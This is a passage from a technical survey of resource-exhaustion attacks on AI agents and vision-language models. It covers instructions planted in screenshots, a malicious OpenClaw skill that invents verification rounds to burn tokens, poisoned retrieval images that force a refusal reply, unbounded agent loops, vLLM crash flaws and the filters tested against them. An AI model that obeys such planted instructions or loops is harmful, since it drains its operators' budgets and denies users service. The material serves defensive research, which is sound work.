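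Existing evidence comes fairly close to showing that readable text in an image can lengthen an agent's chain of calls. Computer-use agents read instructions in screenshots and sometimes follow them, and written claims about unfinished work make an agent run longer. Once a model has read the words in an image, they can affect its next decision much as text from a tool would. An agent that keeps old screenshots in its history also processes the instruction again at every later call.

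Without that persistence, an image would have to steer the agent again at each step. It would add only one step on average if each attempt succeeded half the time, and nine if each succeeded 90% of the time. LoopTrap's texts avoid this problem because they stay in the agent's context and set up several phases of work at once. An image could do the same only while the agent keeps the screenshot or has copied the instruction into its own notes.

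The size of the effect is much less certain. LoopTrap placed its text in results the agent had requested, which makes the text more credible than a pop-up. On the BBC pages, where a pop-up had little to do with the agent's task, the computer-use agents completed the planted task in at most 17% of cases. The Gmail agent's results also suggest that loops are harder to cause than single actions.

If a planted image works in 37% of runs, the rate for Claude Sonnet 3.7 on Booking.com, and each affected run takes 3.57 times as many steps, the average run would take almost twice as many steps as normal. This estimate is speculative because it combines results from different agents and tasks, but it suggests that an ordinary instruction in an image would more often add a moderate number of steps than start an endless chain. The much larger increases in the tool-server and denial-of-wallet studies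 depend on an attacker who answers each of the agent's calls.

The inference is weaker for adversarial perturbations. AgentHijack's patches required the target model's weights and a fixed place on the screen, and only one in five changed the computer as intended. Making an agent write one short command is also simpler than influencing its judgement across many different screens. An attacker who can trigger a terminal command may not need a chain of model calls, since a single command could start a program that uses up the computer's resources.

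## Proofs and measurements of expensive image searches

The evidence that an image can slow down a search is less direct than the evidence that one can cause long answers. Researchers have timed different search designs and found conditions under which popular indexes fail, but none of that work used an image built to slow a search.

### The stages of an image search

Suppose a shopper uploads a photograph to find similar products, and a vision-language model describes the best matches. A typical system works in four stages:

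1. An embedding model turns the photograph into one or more embeddings. The cost depends on the size of the model and the number of patches into which it divides the picture.
2. A vector index finds perhaps a few hundred candidates. The cost is roughly the number of stored embeddings it compares with the query, multiplied by the length of each embedding.
3. A reranker compares the query with each candidate in more detail and sorts them. The cost is the number of candidates multiplied by the cost of one detailed comparison.
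4. The vision-language model reads the best matches as images and writes an answer. The cost depends on how many images it receives and how large they are.

If the system shrinks every upload to the same size, the embedding stage takes the same amount of computation for every image. The computation in later stages varies more and depends mostly on how the operator built the search.

### One embedding per page or a thousand

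The most expensive common design is late interaction. It gives a page the score

score = Σᵢ maxⱼ (qᵢ · pⱼ)

where qᵢ is the i-th embedding of the query and pⱼ is the j-th embedding of the page. For each part of the query, the system finds the most similar part of the page, and then it adds up these best similarities. A full search therefore takes

Q × P × N × d

multiplications, where Q is the number of embeddings in the query, P the number per page, N the number of pages and d the length of each embedding.

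Yeroyan (2026), in *Visual RAG Toolkit*, works through an example with ColPali, a model that turns each page into 1,024 embeddings of 128 numbers. A short text question has about 10 embeddings, so searching 10,000 pages takes 10 × 1,024 × 10,000 × 128 = 1.31 × 10¹⁰ multiplications. Using a single 128-number embedding for the query and for each page would take 1.28 × 10⁶, about 10,000 times fewer. In practice the gap is smaller because models that produce one embedding per page often use longer embeddings. Compared with a model that uses single embeddings of 4,096 numbers, ColPali's late interaction would take 320 times as many multiplications.

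The example assumes a text query. If a system accepted an image as the query and kept all 1,024 of its embeddings, the same search would take 1.34 × 10¹² multiplications, about 100 times as many as the text query. An ordinary picture would require as much computation as a malicious one, but a service that charges the same for text and image searches would lose far more money on image searches.

Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Stellar*, measured the resources late interaction uses on a server without a graphics processor. They compared exhaustive late interaction, a version that filters the pages and compresses their embeddings, and their own system, Stellar. Stellar represents each page with about 200 weighted vocabulary entries, uses these to select 100 candidate pages, and applies late interaction only to those. All the queries were text.

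| Pages in the collection | Exhaustive | Filtered and compressed | Stellar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 741 | 73 ms | 46 ms | 50 ms |
| 8,066 | 649 ms | 262 ms | 42 ms |
| 400,000 | 42,115 ms | 613 ms | 110 ms |

On the largest collection, exhaustive search took 42 seconds per query, 383 times as long as Stellar, and needed about 147 gigabytes of memory, while Stellar needed one. It was no more accurate, ranking the right page first for 74.5% of the queries, compared with 75.5% for Stellar.

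*VecDBLens* (Zhou, Kang and colleagues, 2026) found a smaller gap for text documents searched on a graphics processor. On a collection of 57,638 financial documents, exhaustive late interaction took 109 milliseconds, and a search that reranked 100 candidates took 7.2 milliseconds. On 5,183 scientific abstracts, exhaustive search took 9.9 milliseconds, and reranking 1,000 candidates took 10.9. Filtering itself takes time, so it speeds up a search only when it removes most of the collection.

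#### What two-stage search saves

To filter pages, Yeroyan's system averages the embeddings in each row of a ColPali page, which reduces 1,024 embeddings to 32. It searches these shorter versions first, then reranks 256 candidates with the full embeddings. In the example with 10,000 pages, the first stage takes 4.1 × 10⁸ multiplications and the second takes 3.4 × 10⁸. Together they take about an eighteenth as many multiplications as the exhaustive search.

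On 3,006 pages, the formula predicts that two-stage search would cut the work more than eightfold, but measured throughput on two 3-billion-parameter models rose only about fourfold. Overheads that the formula leaves out probably explain the difference. Accuracy among the first ten results hardly changed on those models but fell more on a smaller one.

For a text query, the formula gives a saving proportional to the number of embeddings removed from each page, although Yeroyan describes it as quadratic. The quadratic relationship applies when a system compares two whole pages, because both have 1,024 embeddings. One such comparison takes 134 million multiplications. A system that arranges its pages in a graph makes many of these comparisons whenever it adds a page, so an attacker who can upload documents may be able to cause expensive work without running a search.

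### How a graph index finds its way

Zhou, Kang and colleagues searched about a million news photographs, each represented by one embedding. Exhaustive search processed 13.8 text queries per second, while HNSW, a widely used graph index, processed 1,899 per second on the same processors and kept 99% of the accuracy.

HNSW (Hierarchical Navigable Small World) links each stored embedding to some of its near neighbours, so that a search can move from one to the next. *RoarGraph* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes the HNSW graph as having several layers. The bottom layer contains every embedding, and each layer above it contains a smaller selection. A search starts in the top layer and keeps moving to the neighbour closest to the query. When no neighbour is closer than the current embedding, the search drops to the next layer. The sparse upper layers let it cross the collection in a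 few long steps.

On the bottom layer, the search keeps a list of the embeddings closest to the query found so far, up to a fixed number called the search width. At each step it takes the closest one whose neighbours it has not yet examined, compares those neighbours with the query and updates the list. When it has examined the neighbours of everything on the list, it stops and returns the closest embeddings.

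A wider list makes the search less likely to stop too early but requires more comparisons. The method is fast as long as each step brings the search closer to the answer, so an attacker would want to break that condition.

### Collections on which the shortcut fails

Indyk and Xu (2023), in *Worst-case Performance of Popular Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search Implementations*, proved a worst-case guarantee for one version of DiskANN, a graph index developed at Microsoft. When this version builds its graph, it drops a link only if another link leads much closer to the same place. As a result, every embedding links either directly to any given target or to another embedding at most 1/α as far from that target, where α is usually set to 2.

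Let t be the distance from the query to its true nearest neighbour, and dᵢ the distance from the query to the point that the search has reached after i steps. That point is at most dᵢ + t from the nearest neighbour. The next step can therefore reach a point whose distance from the query is at most

dᵢ₊₁ ≤ (dᵢ + t)/α + t

Applying this repeatedly gives

dᵢ ≤ d₀/αⁱ + t × (α + 1)/(α − 1)

With α = 2, the first term halves at every step and the second is 3t, so the search reaches a result at most about three times as far from the query as the best one. The number of steps this takes grows only with the logarithm of the ratio between the largest and smallest distances in the collection.

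This guarantee has limits. The bound on the number of links per point contains the factor (4α)ᵏ, where k measures how many independent directions the data really vary in. For α = 2 and k = 10, that factor is about a billion. Building the graph is also too slow for large collections, and Indyk and Xu needed several hundred hours beyond 100,000 points. They proved that the factor of three cannot be improved in general, because on some collections the search must go through almost every point to find a better answer.

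HNSW does not have this guarantee, because its rule for dropping links corresponds to α = 1, and the first term then never shrinks. The faster way of building DiskANN that people use in practice also lacks the guarantee. Indyk and Xu constructed difficult collections of up to two million points in a plane for these indexes and ran the developers' own software on them.

In rough outline, the trap for HNSW has one large block containing most of the points and two smaller blocks, each containing about a tenth of the collection. The search soon enters the small block nearest the query, but nothing in that block links to the correct answer. The other small block links to it, but all its points are farther from the query, so the search goes through the whole nearer block first.

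In most of these tests, HNSW, DiskANN and a third index, NSG, found good results only once the search width reached about 10% of the collection. The work needed for a good answer therefore grew in proportion to the number of stored points. In a further test at a width of exactly 10%, ten indexes found on average between 0% and 42% of the five nearest neighbours.

These measurements come from constructed data and do not prove that every search can become this slow. To recreate the trap, an attacker would have to control how most of the collection is arranged, which one query image cannot do. Indyk and Xu leave open whether someone could choose queries that cause similarly slow searches in a real collection.

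### Queries unlike the stored images

Even ordinary use produces some difficult queries. Models such as CLIP place captions near matching pictures in a shared space, but texts as a group occupy a different region from images. A text query is therefore far from all the stored images, and its nearest neighbours tend to be far from one another. Because the graph links similar images, it may not connect these neighbours.

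Chen and colleagues measured the effect on LAION, a collection of 10 million images, using HNSW. To find 95% of the ten nearest neighbours, a text query had to visit 14,374 stored embeddings and an image query 1,568, so image queries normally take less computation. Even the text query visited about 0.14% of the collection, far below the 10% that searches needed on Indyk and Xu's constructed data.

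An attacker who has the embedding model's weights could plausibly alter an image so that its embedding lies where text embeddings usually do, because small pixel changes can move an image's embedding a long way. If the altered image behaved like a text query, the search would need about nine times as many comparisons for the same accuracy. But anyone who can type a query into the same system could get that effect with an ordinary sentence.

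Newer indexes also reduce the penalty. RoarGraph uses past text queries to link images that such queries tend to find together, and it ran up to 3.56 times as fast as earlier indexes. *Dynamically Detect and Fix Hardness for Efficient Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search* (Hua, Mo and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to repair the graph as new queries arrive, and reports searches up to 2.25 times as fast as RoarGraph's at 99% accuracy. *Adapting Graph Construction with Learned Matrices for Cross-Modal Vector Search* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents an index that measures distance differently when it chooses links. It reached up to 2.97 times the throughput of the fastest earlier index for text queries.

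These methods learn from past queries, so they may be weak against an attacker who sends unfamiliar ones. On the e-commerce platform that Hua and colleagues studied, about 10% of the queries in a later period were already far from the earlier ones.

### Worse answers instead of slower ones

The comparisons above measure how much work a search needs to reach a fixed accuracy. A running service usually fixes the search width instead, and the search stops when its list has nothing more to examine, whether or not it has found the right images. The number of steps can still vary somewhat, but a difficult query mostly makes the answer less accurate.

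Wu and colleagues tested three conventional graph indexes with a width of 32 on WebVid, a collection of videos. Between 11.4% and 13.6% of text queries found none of their ten nearest neighbours. On CC3M, a collection of captioned images, fewer than 1% of queries missed all ten, but at most 41% found all ten. Hua and colleagues saw the same loss of accuracy on the e-commerce platform. They note that the usual remedy, a longer list, makes searches slower.

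The attack increases computation only if a person or program widens the search in response. When Wu and colleagues doubled the search width from 32 to 64 on one recent index, the share of CC3M queries with incomplete results fell from 47% to 28%, but the search needed 54% more comparisons.

Suppose a service started with a search width of 32 and doubled it, up to 1,024, whenever the results looked poor. If each doubling increased the number of comparisons by 54%, all six attempts together would take about 23 times as many comparisons as the first. Growth might differ at larger widths, but the example shows why automatic retries need a limit. If an operator instead responds to complaints about poor results by raising the width for everybody, easy queries become slower too.

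### How an image could raise the cost

An attacker may gain more by increasing the number of searches or the number of candidates to rerank than by targeting the index. On LAION, the graph search for the difficult text query takes 14,374 × 512, or about 7.4 million, multiplications. Reranking 256 pages with late interaction takes 336 million for a text query and 34 billion for an image query with 1,024 embeddings. In the text case, the graph search would account for only about 2% of the multiplications, although its share of the running time would be larger because it reads from scattered places in memory.

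Some systems detect the objects in an uploaded picture, crop each one and search for it separately, so the number of searches can depend on the picture. A photograph of a crowded shelf could lead to 20 searches, while a photograph of one shoe leads to one. Seo and colleagues added dense objects to pictures to raise the power use of object detectors, and similar pictures might also multiply the searches that follow detection. A cap on the number of crops per picture would limit these searches.

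The number of results matters most when a vision-language model reads them. Five images at Claude's highest resolution cost about $0.19 at Claude Fable 5.2's input price. If searches on 20 crops each returned five images and the system passed them all on, the model would receive 478,400 tokens, costing $3.83. Merging the results and passing on only the best five would keep the input cost at about $0.19.

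Longer candidate lists slow searches less than calculated. When Zhou, Kang and colleagues raised the number of candidates from 100 to 1,000 in their text tests, search time rose by only about 60%. Removing the filter has a much larger effect, and if a request could make the 400,000-page system switch from Stellar's method to exhaustive search, its search time would rise 383-fold. Assuming that processing time rose by the same factor, by the earlier formula such requests could overload a server at 80% load if they made up about 0.07% of traffic.

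A search filter, such as a price range, can have a similar effect. Zhou, Kang and colleagues searched 990,000 embeddings with filters of different breadth, using a method that compares the query with every item the filter admits. The method answered 1,159 queries per second when the filter admitted 0.01% of the items, but 0.53 per second when the filter admitted half of them. An index designed for filtered search slowed only about fourfold. The attacker would need control over the filter but no special image.

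An agent can multiply the computation in any of these cases if it responds to poor results by searching again. Searching 20 crops in each of five rounds would turn one request into 100 searches. But in most of these cases, the image only determines how much of the allowed computation the request uses. The operator decides whether to allow 20 crops, 100 results or an exhaustive search.

None of the studies above directly tests these possibilities. Such a test would have to compare ordinary and altered query images on the same index and record the number of comparisons, the processing time and the accuracy. Without the accuracy, researchers couldn't distinguish a harder search from a failed one.

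### Poisoned collections: useless results at normal speed

Researchers have shown that malicious entries can spoil a search, and some call this denial of service. The term is fair because users can no longer get useful answers, but the attacks do not increase the system's workload.

In *One Pic is All it Takes*, Shereen, Ristea and colleagues (2025) planted one altered page image in a collection of 1,000 pages. They used the weights of both the embedding model and the vision-language model to alter the image, changing each colour value by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. The image was meant to appear in the results for every query and make the vision-language model reply "I will not reply to you!"

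With CLIP as the embedding model, the image ranked first for 90% to 98% of the test queries. With ColPali and GME, two newer models made for document search, it never ranked first but reached the top five for 5% to 19% of queries. Images built without knowledge of the target's models never ranked first either. The successful version probably saves computation, because a six-word refusal takes fewer tokens than a normal answer.

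The Black-Hole attack works directly on the stored embeddings. In *Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database?*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) noticed that the centre of a collection is usually almost empty, although a point there is closer to most queries than the real entries are. They divided collections into clusters and inserted malicious embeddings near the centre of each. When they inserted malicious entries equal to about 1% of the collection, those entries made up roughly 80% of the top ten results. The attack affected up to 94.4% of queries.

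The attacker must be able to insert embeddings, for example by publishing a dataset that others load into their own databases. An ordinary upload form gives the attacker less control, because the system computes the embedding from the image. The attack does not change how many results a search returns, so there is little reason to expect the search to take longer.

Poisoning could still become a form of resource exhaustion if the planted image also made the model write at length. Shereen and colleagues trained their image to make the model produce one chosen sentence, and RECITE used a similar loss to start a repetitive answer. A single stored page that was retrieved for many users' questions and also triggered long answers could exhaust resources without further requests from the attacker. Neither team tested this combination. If the retriever were ColPali or GME, the page would seldom reach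 the vision-language model.

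## What code audits, red-team deployments and incident reports show

The laboratory attacks on agents do not show how often working software lacks the limits that would stop them. Three code audits from 2026 found such limits missing in public projects, and two teams used up resources in real agent software they ran themselves. Security advisories also describe flaws that let a single image take down a model server. None of this work documents an attacker using an image to exhaust a live service.

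### Loops without a firm limit

Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, searched for what they call infinite agentic loops, in which an agent can keep calling a model, a tool or another agent with no firm limit on the number of rounds. Despite the name, such a loop may well end by itself, but it counts as a flaw because nothing guarantees that it will.

The team collected 6,549 Python projects from the code-sharing site GitHub, leaving out tutorials and the agent frameworks themselves. Its program, IAL-Scan, examines code without running it. It traces each path by which a model's output can lead to another model call, then checks whether a limit covers that path. The scan found 340 candidates. A language model discarded most of them, leaving 74, and the researchers confirmed 68 of these by hand, in 47 projects.

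One of the loops is in Bisheng, an open-source agent application. Its code for models from the Chinese company Moonshot works as follows:

1. The program sends the conversation to the model.
2. If the model asks for a web search, the program adds that request and a tool message to the conversation.
3. The program sends the longer conversation back to the model, and repeats this until the model answers without asking for a tool.

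The loop therefore ends only if the model stops calling tools. The code sets no maximum number of searches and no time limit. A break statement runs when the model calls any tool other than web search, but it exits only the inner loop, which goes through the model's list of tool calls. The outer loop then runs the model again.

A limit can also fail to cover the whole loop. Suppose an agent may take at most ten turns, and a second program checks its answer and restarts it whenever the answer fails. The agent can then be restarted indefinitely, even though each run stays within ten turns. IAL-Scan therefore checks whether a limit covers the whole repeated path, not just whether one exists nearby.

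Many of these loops can occur without an attacker. In LiteRAG, the program requests a plan from a model and repeats the request whenever it can't parse the reply or rejects the plan. A model that keeps returning malformed text would keep the loop going. Retry loops like this were the most common type, with 17 of the 68, followed by repeated tool calls (16) and conversations between agents with no limit on turns (14).

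In 19 of the loops, the conversation history grows until it fills the model's context window, which ends the loop. A retry loop that sends the same prompt each time has no such limit. If it sent 2,000 tokens every five seconds, it would make 17,280 calls and cost about $276 a day at Claude Fable 5.2's input price without caching.

The 47 projects are 0.7% of those that Hou and colleagues scanned. The true share is probably higher, because the team found seven more loops when it reviewed the results of two other detection methods. IAL-Scan also doesn't flag an agent that does useless work within a valid limit, which is what most of the LoopTrap attacks caused. But the team didn't run or attack the loops, so the count includes projects where a runaway chain could happen and doesn't measure how often one does. Many of the projects may also have few users, since a single GitHub star was enough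 for inclusion.

### Requests that fill memory or disk space

An agent can exhaust the computer it runs on as well as its owner's model budget. In *Autonomy Comes with Costs*, Luo, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested 20 popular open-source agents that users reach through a web service. Their program, AgentDoS, finds where an agent stores data, then has a language model write requests that lead the agent there. It revises the requests until they use so much memory or disk space that the agent stops responding.

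The team found 36 flaws in 16 of the 20 agents. Fifteen of the flaws have since received identifiers in CVE, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities.

In one example, an agent that downloads files for users limits each session to about ten turns and each download to 30 seconds, which the team estimates at roughly 300 megabytes. Both limits work as intended, but the downloaded files stay on the disk. An attacker can fill the disk by repeatedly opening a new session and downloading another file. Fewer than 35 downloads would fill a 10-gigabyte disk, the team's default for the tests.

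Luo and colleagues deliberately gave each agent the minimum hardware it needed, and the small disk makes the attack look faster than it would be on a large server. More disk space would only delay the failure if the agent never deletes anything.

All the attacks used text requests. An attacker could instead have the agent download large image files, but the harm would come from the size of the files, regardless of what the pictures show.

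AgentDoS found no flaw in four agents, but IAL-Scan found an unbounded loop in one of them, Bisheng. Each program looks for one kind of fault, so a clean result from one is little evidence that the other would find nothing.

### Few limits in tool servers

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared standard for connecting models to outside programs. Zhang, Xia and colleagues, whose denial-of-wallet experiments measured how tool results build up in an agent's history, also examined the code of public MCP projects. They looked for limits on input size, request rate, repeated calls and spending.

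A quick scan of 3,830 projects found a genuine safeguard in 71 (1.9%), but for most projects it covered just one file. The team then audited all the code in a random sample of 95 and found a safeguard in 17 (17.9%). The scan had missed 16 of those 17, so the audit's figure is much more reliable, though the sample is small and the true share could be anywhere from about 12% to 27%.

Of the 17 projects, nine limited repeated calls, seven limited the request rate and five limited input size. Only one limited cost, and none had all four safeguards. The audit could not detect limits that an operator sets outside the code, for example in a server's configuration.

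It is also debatable whether a tool server should have such limits. The maintainers of MCP's Python toolkit closed the team's report of the problem, replying that the host application, the program that runs the agent, is responsible for limiting what goes back to the model. This is reasonable, because a tool server handles only its own calls and has no record of the total bill. A missing cost limit in a tool server is therefore not necessarily a flaw, but it becomes one in practice if the host has no limit either, as in the projects that Hou and colleagues identified.

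### Agents that kept running

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) set up six agents on OpenClaw, an open-source program that connects a language model to chat, email, files and a command line. Twenty AI researchers then acted as a red team, attacking the agents for two weeks to find their weaknesses. The agents used real tools, but they ran on isolated virtual machines as part of an experiment.

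The idea of testing for loops came from a false alarm. Two agents seemed to be answering each other endlessly, and their owner panicked and shut one down. In fact, a person had been prompting them every few messages to write more.

The team then tried to cause a real loop. A researcher who did not own the agents made four attempts through ordinary chat messages:

- **Watching files.** The researcher asked an agent called Ash to check its files until nothing changed. Ash waited about three minutes, found no further changes and stopped.
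- **Watching a file that each check alters.** Ash started two background scripts with no end condition and reported that the setup was complete.
- **Comparing notes.** Ash contacted another agent, Flux, which began to treat its own messages as coming from a second copy of itself. Flux ended the exchange after about six minutes.
- **Relaying messages.** The researcher told both agents to answer each other's messages and add a follow-up question. They continued for at least nine days.

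The nine-day exchange used about 60,000 tokens. Even at GPT-6 Astra's output price, that would cost only $3, though it would cost more if the token count excludes the history that the agents reread before each message. A loop can run for a long time and cost little if its rounds are short or far apart.

The background scripts run without the model, so they use no tokens, but they occupy the server and continue after the conversation has ended. A limit on the agent's steps would not stop a script the agent had already started. During the relay, Flux also set up a scheduled job to check for new messages indefinitely.

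In a separate test, a researcher took down the agents' email server by sending more than ten emails, each with an attachment of about 10 megabytes. She had also asked the agents to remember their conversations with her, and their memory files grew with every exchange. The agents did not warn their owner about the growing storage use.

Shapira and colleagues chose these individual cases to show what can go wrong, so they can't be used to estimate a failure rate. The agents also worked less independently than their design allowed. Scheduled tasks often failed to start, and people initiated most of the actions. All the loop tests used text.

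#### A malicious skill in a working agent

OpenClaw users can add skills, which are packages of instructions and code that other people write. In *Clawdrain*, Dong and Lu (2026) built a malicious skill. They wrote in its instructions that a data provider supposedly requires several rounds of verification. In each round, the agent has to supply a long list of numbers, and the skill's script rejects any shortened list. After the last round, the script releases the information the user wanted.

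The team ran the skill in its own OpenClaw installation and paid for the model calls. The table gives median results for the most demanding version, which has five rounds of 2,000 numbers each.

| Model | Input tokens, normal request | Input tokens with the skill | Increase | Cost at list prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13,337 | 218,697 | 16.4× | $0.02 → $0.29 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 54,011 | 154,844 | 2.9× | $0.008 → $0.023 |
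| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60,593 | 310,394 | 5.1× | $0.19 → $1.01 |

Claude did not return the expected result, so its user would have paid the most and received nothing useful. The dollar figures are too high for all three models because the team applied the full rate to cached input, which made up 91% to 95% of all input.

*Beyond Max Tokens* used almost the same trick on a simulated agent, and Mistral Large wrote an average of 57,255 tokens per question. In the OpenClaw tests, no model's median exceeded 5,333 tokens. The gap is partly due to the different models, but more to the fact that a real agent has a command line. The OpenClaw agents soon wrote short scripts to generate the numbers instead of writing them out. Most of the remaining token use came from rereading the instructions and history at every additional call.

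The 16.4-fold increase is a ratio of medians, so individual runs can differ. Dong and Lu compared one successful Gemini run with its matching normal request and found an 8.9-fold increase. The successful run made nine more model calls and took 56 seconds longer.

The skill, like the malicious tool server, is a text attack that an image alone could not reproduce, and the user has to install it first. But the result suggests that laboratory figures for forced output may be too high for agents that can write code.

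### Images that crash a model server

The most direct evidence about images comes from vLLM, open-source software that organisations use to run models on their own servers. According to the public vulnerability database entry *GHSA-grg2-63fw-f2qr* (OSV, 2026), a single-pixel image could crash a vLLM server running an Idefics3-type model. The software misread the order of the image's dimensions and expected 17 image patches when there were only nine. It did not handle the resulting error, so the engine shut down for all users.

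This is denial of service without resource exhaustion, because the server does almost no work before it fails. Neither an output cap nor a limit on visual tokens would make a difference.

A second flaw does exhaust a resource, the server's memory. A user can send vLLM a video as a series of JPEG images, and the software normally reads no more than 32 frames. According to the vulnerability tracker of NixOS, a Linux distribution, part of the code skipped this limit, so one request with thousands of images could use up the memory. The server has to decompress each JPEG, and a frame of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels then takes up about 6.2 megabytes, so 5,000 of them would need 31 gigabytes.

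A third case exploits image handling using only text. vLLM uses special tokens to mark where a picture belongs in the prompt. A user could type those tokens without attaching a picture, and the software would crash when it looked for the missing image data, as NixOS also reports.

| Input | Effect | First affected version | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-pixel image, Idefics3 models only | Server crashes | 0.6.4 | 0.12.0 |
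| Thousands of JPEG frames in one request | Server runs out of memory | 0.7.0 | 0.19.0 |
| Text that imitates image markers | Worker process crashes | 0.6.1 | 0.20.0 |

OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2302* (2026) appears to describe the same JPEG flaw but lists a different range of affected versions, starting at 0.8.0.

Some servers also accept image embeddings precomputed by the user. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Vllm package*, a list of known vLLM flaws, includes one dating back to version 0.5.5 in which embeddings of the wrong shape crashed the server. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2019* (2026) links to the code change that fixed it. For operators who cannot update, the entry suggests restricting access to trusted users or turning off all inputs except text, which means losing image input altogether.

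Several entries on GitLab's list resemble the JPEG flaw, in that a limit exists but doesn't cover every way to trigger the same work. A limit on the length of audio files applied to transcription but not to chat. Another, on the number of video frames, did not cover a setting that users could change for the Qwen2-VL and Qwen3-VL models. Adding 74 bytes to a request raised the server's peak memory use sixfold, from 2,271 to 13,629 mebibytes.

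These flaws are easier to fix than a model's tendency to keep writing, because a software update removes them. They are also easier to exploit on an unpatched server, since the attacker needs no gradients or repeated queries. The one-pixel image, for instance, works on every unpatched server that runs an Idefics3 model. The advisories establish that the flaws exist but do not report that anyone used these images against a live service.

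### Accidents, attacks and missing reports

There are reports of runaway agents outside research. Hou and colleagues cite a 2024 complaint to the developers of CrewAI, an agent framework, about an infinite loop that occurred when agents could delegate work to one another. In a 2026 report about another framework, LangGraph, an agent looped until the built-in limit stopped it, but the user still paid for every step before that.

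Zhang, Xia and colleagues also cite a catalogue by Khan (2026) of 63 incidents in which agents overran their budgets. These incidents show that overruns happen, but calculating how often would also require a count of the agents that stayed within their budgets.

Many runaway loops are probably accidents. A parsing error, an empty answer or two agents that keep replying to each other can cause one, and the resulting bill looks the same as one from an attack. People watching the system can also misjudge what is happening, as the false alarm in *Agents of Chaos* shows.

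Public reports probably also understate the problem. A company that pays an unexpected bill has little reason to publicize it, and a provider may treat a few very long answers as ordinary variation. An attack through an image would be especially easy to miss, because a perturbed picture looks normal and an operator may delete uploads soon after processing them. To trace a high bill to an image, an investigator would need the original file, the exact model and a record of every call, and would have to show that the same request with an unaltered picture costs much less.

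## Tests of filters that inspect the image or the output

An operator who can't tell perturbed images from normal ones can still apply the same filter to every upload, such as compressing it before the model processes it. Other filters check the user's text, an agent's screenshots or the answer as the model generates it. In tests with images, simple filters left most of the extra resource use caused by the attacks, and the one that reduced it most also changed many normal answers.

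### Altering the image before the model reads it

A service may be able to destroy an adversarial perturbation by changing the image's pixel values. JPEG compression discards fine detail, and blurring mixes neighbouring pixels. A median filter replaces each pixel with the middle value in its neighbourhood. Colour reduction rounds each colour value to one of a few levels.

Ni and colleagues tested ten defences on their five open models, with an output cap of 512 tokens. Eight alter the image, one cleans the prompt and one stops repetitive answers. The table shows the average percentage by which they reduced answer length, response time and energy use for an attacked request. The nine-defence average also includes two stronger JPEG settings.

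| Defence | JPPO | Verbose Images | LingoLoop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light JPEG compression | 1.5 | 10.8 | 12.6 |
| Resizing and restoring | 8.7 | 9.8 | 15.3 |
| Colour reduction to 32 levels | −2.2 | 6.4 | 8.8 |
| Colour reduction to 16 levels | 7.4 | 8.9 | 16.8 |
| Gaussian blur | 1.5 | 15.6 | 24.5 |
| Median filter | 7.2 | 13.5 | 18.9 |
| Prompt cleaning | 5.8 | 11.1 | 20.7 |
| Average of all nine defences above the last row | 5.0 | 11.7 | 17.5 |
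| Stopping on repetition | 3.7 | 10.8 | 5.7 |

These reductions are small compared with the attacks' effects. On Qwen2.5-VL, the nine defences cut JPPO's resource use by an average of 2.8%. The same percentage cut in response time on COCO would shorten an attacked request from 24.0 seconds to 23.4, while a normal request takes 4.6. The defences probably weaken JPPO less than the other attacks because image filters don't change its text prompt.

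The size of the perturbation helps explain the difference between the two colour reductions. These attacks change a value by at most 8 on the scale from 0 to 255. With 32 levels, neighbouring levels are about 8 apart, so a change of 8 usually makes a value round to the next level. With 16 levels, the spacing is 17, and the same change does this only about half the time.

The results also vary widely between models. Reducing colour to 16 levels cut the resource use caused by JPPO by 30.5% on BLIP-2 but by only 0.5% on Qwen2.5-VL. Blurring raised it by 9.3% on BLIP-2 and lowered it by 7.5% on LLaVA-NeXT. An operator would therefore have to test a filter on the model in use rather than rely on the averages.

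Xing and colleagues found larger reductions when they tested four image filters against ChronoPatch on Qwen3-VL-8B. The attack alone made answers 111% longer than normal. After JPEG compression, blurring, random resizing with padding, or quantisation, answers were still 45% to 68% longer than normal, which means the filters cut total answer length by 20% to 31%. In the response-time results, the unfiltered attack caused a 142% increase. The paper elsewhere pairs that figure with a different increase in length, so the length and time results may come from different versions of the attack.

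Filters also affect ordinary users. In the same study, JPEG compression changed the average length of normal answers by between −6% and +12%, depending on the model and photographs. Answer length is a poor measure of accuracy, though, and a blur that is harmless in a holiday photograph could make the small print on a scanned invoice unreadable.

### Cleaning and screening the prompt

Ni and colleagues used a prompt cleaner that collapses extra spaces, removes long runs of symbols and deletes phrases repeated several times in a row. It had little to remove from JPPO's prompts, because the attack adds a phrase only if enough of its words are new.

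Cleaning the prompt reduced LingoLoop's resource use by 20.7%, even though LingoLoop changes only the picture and not the user's short question. On BLIP-2, the normal prompt is empty, so there is nothing to clean. The reduction may reflect variation between runs, or the images may depend so closely on the exact prompt that a change in spacing weakens them. In either case, the table may overstate the benefit of the image filters, since only two of the eight did better against LingoLoop than prompt cleaning.

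Content filters look for harmful requests rather than attempts to exhaust resources. Ni and colleagues tested WildGuard, an open model that classifies requests as harmful or harmless, on 2,000 JPPO prompts for each of two target models. It rejected 1.2% of the prompts for Qwen2.5-VL, 0.3% of those for BLIP-2, and none of the normal prompts.

The low rate follows from WildGuard's design. Its categories concern what a request asks for, and a JPPO prompt asks for a description of a photograph. Such a request is dangerous only because of the amount of computation it causes, which a classifier cannot determine from the text. WildGuard also doesn't inspect the image, so when an attack changes only the pixels, WildGuard receives an ordinary question.

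A filter that judges what an image shows would also have difficulty telling the altered pictures from the originals. Ni and colleagues found that the CLIP embeddings of the two had similarities between 0.95 and 0.99, where 1 is the maximum, so the filter would receive almost the same information for both.

WildGuard also made normal requests take 24% longer on Qwen2.5-VL and 21% longer on BLIP-2, even though it ran on a separate graphics processor. It rejected only about one attack in a hundred, so the delay is hard to justify if resource exhaustion is the only concern.

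### Stopping an answer that repeats itself

A rule that ends repetitive answers reduced LingoLoop's resource use by only 5.7%, less than almost any image filter did. This is unexpected because Fu and colleagues designed LingoLoop to trap a model in a loop, which such a rule should stop.

The rule tracks the novelty of the answer, calculated as

novelty = different words so far / all words so far

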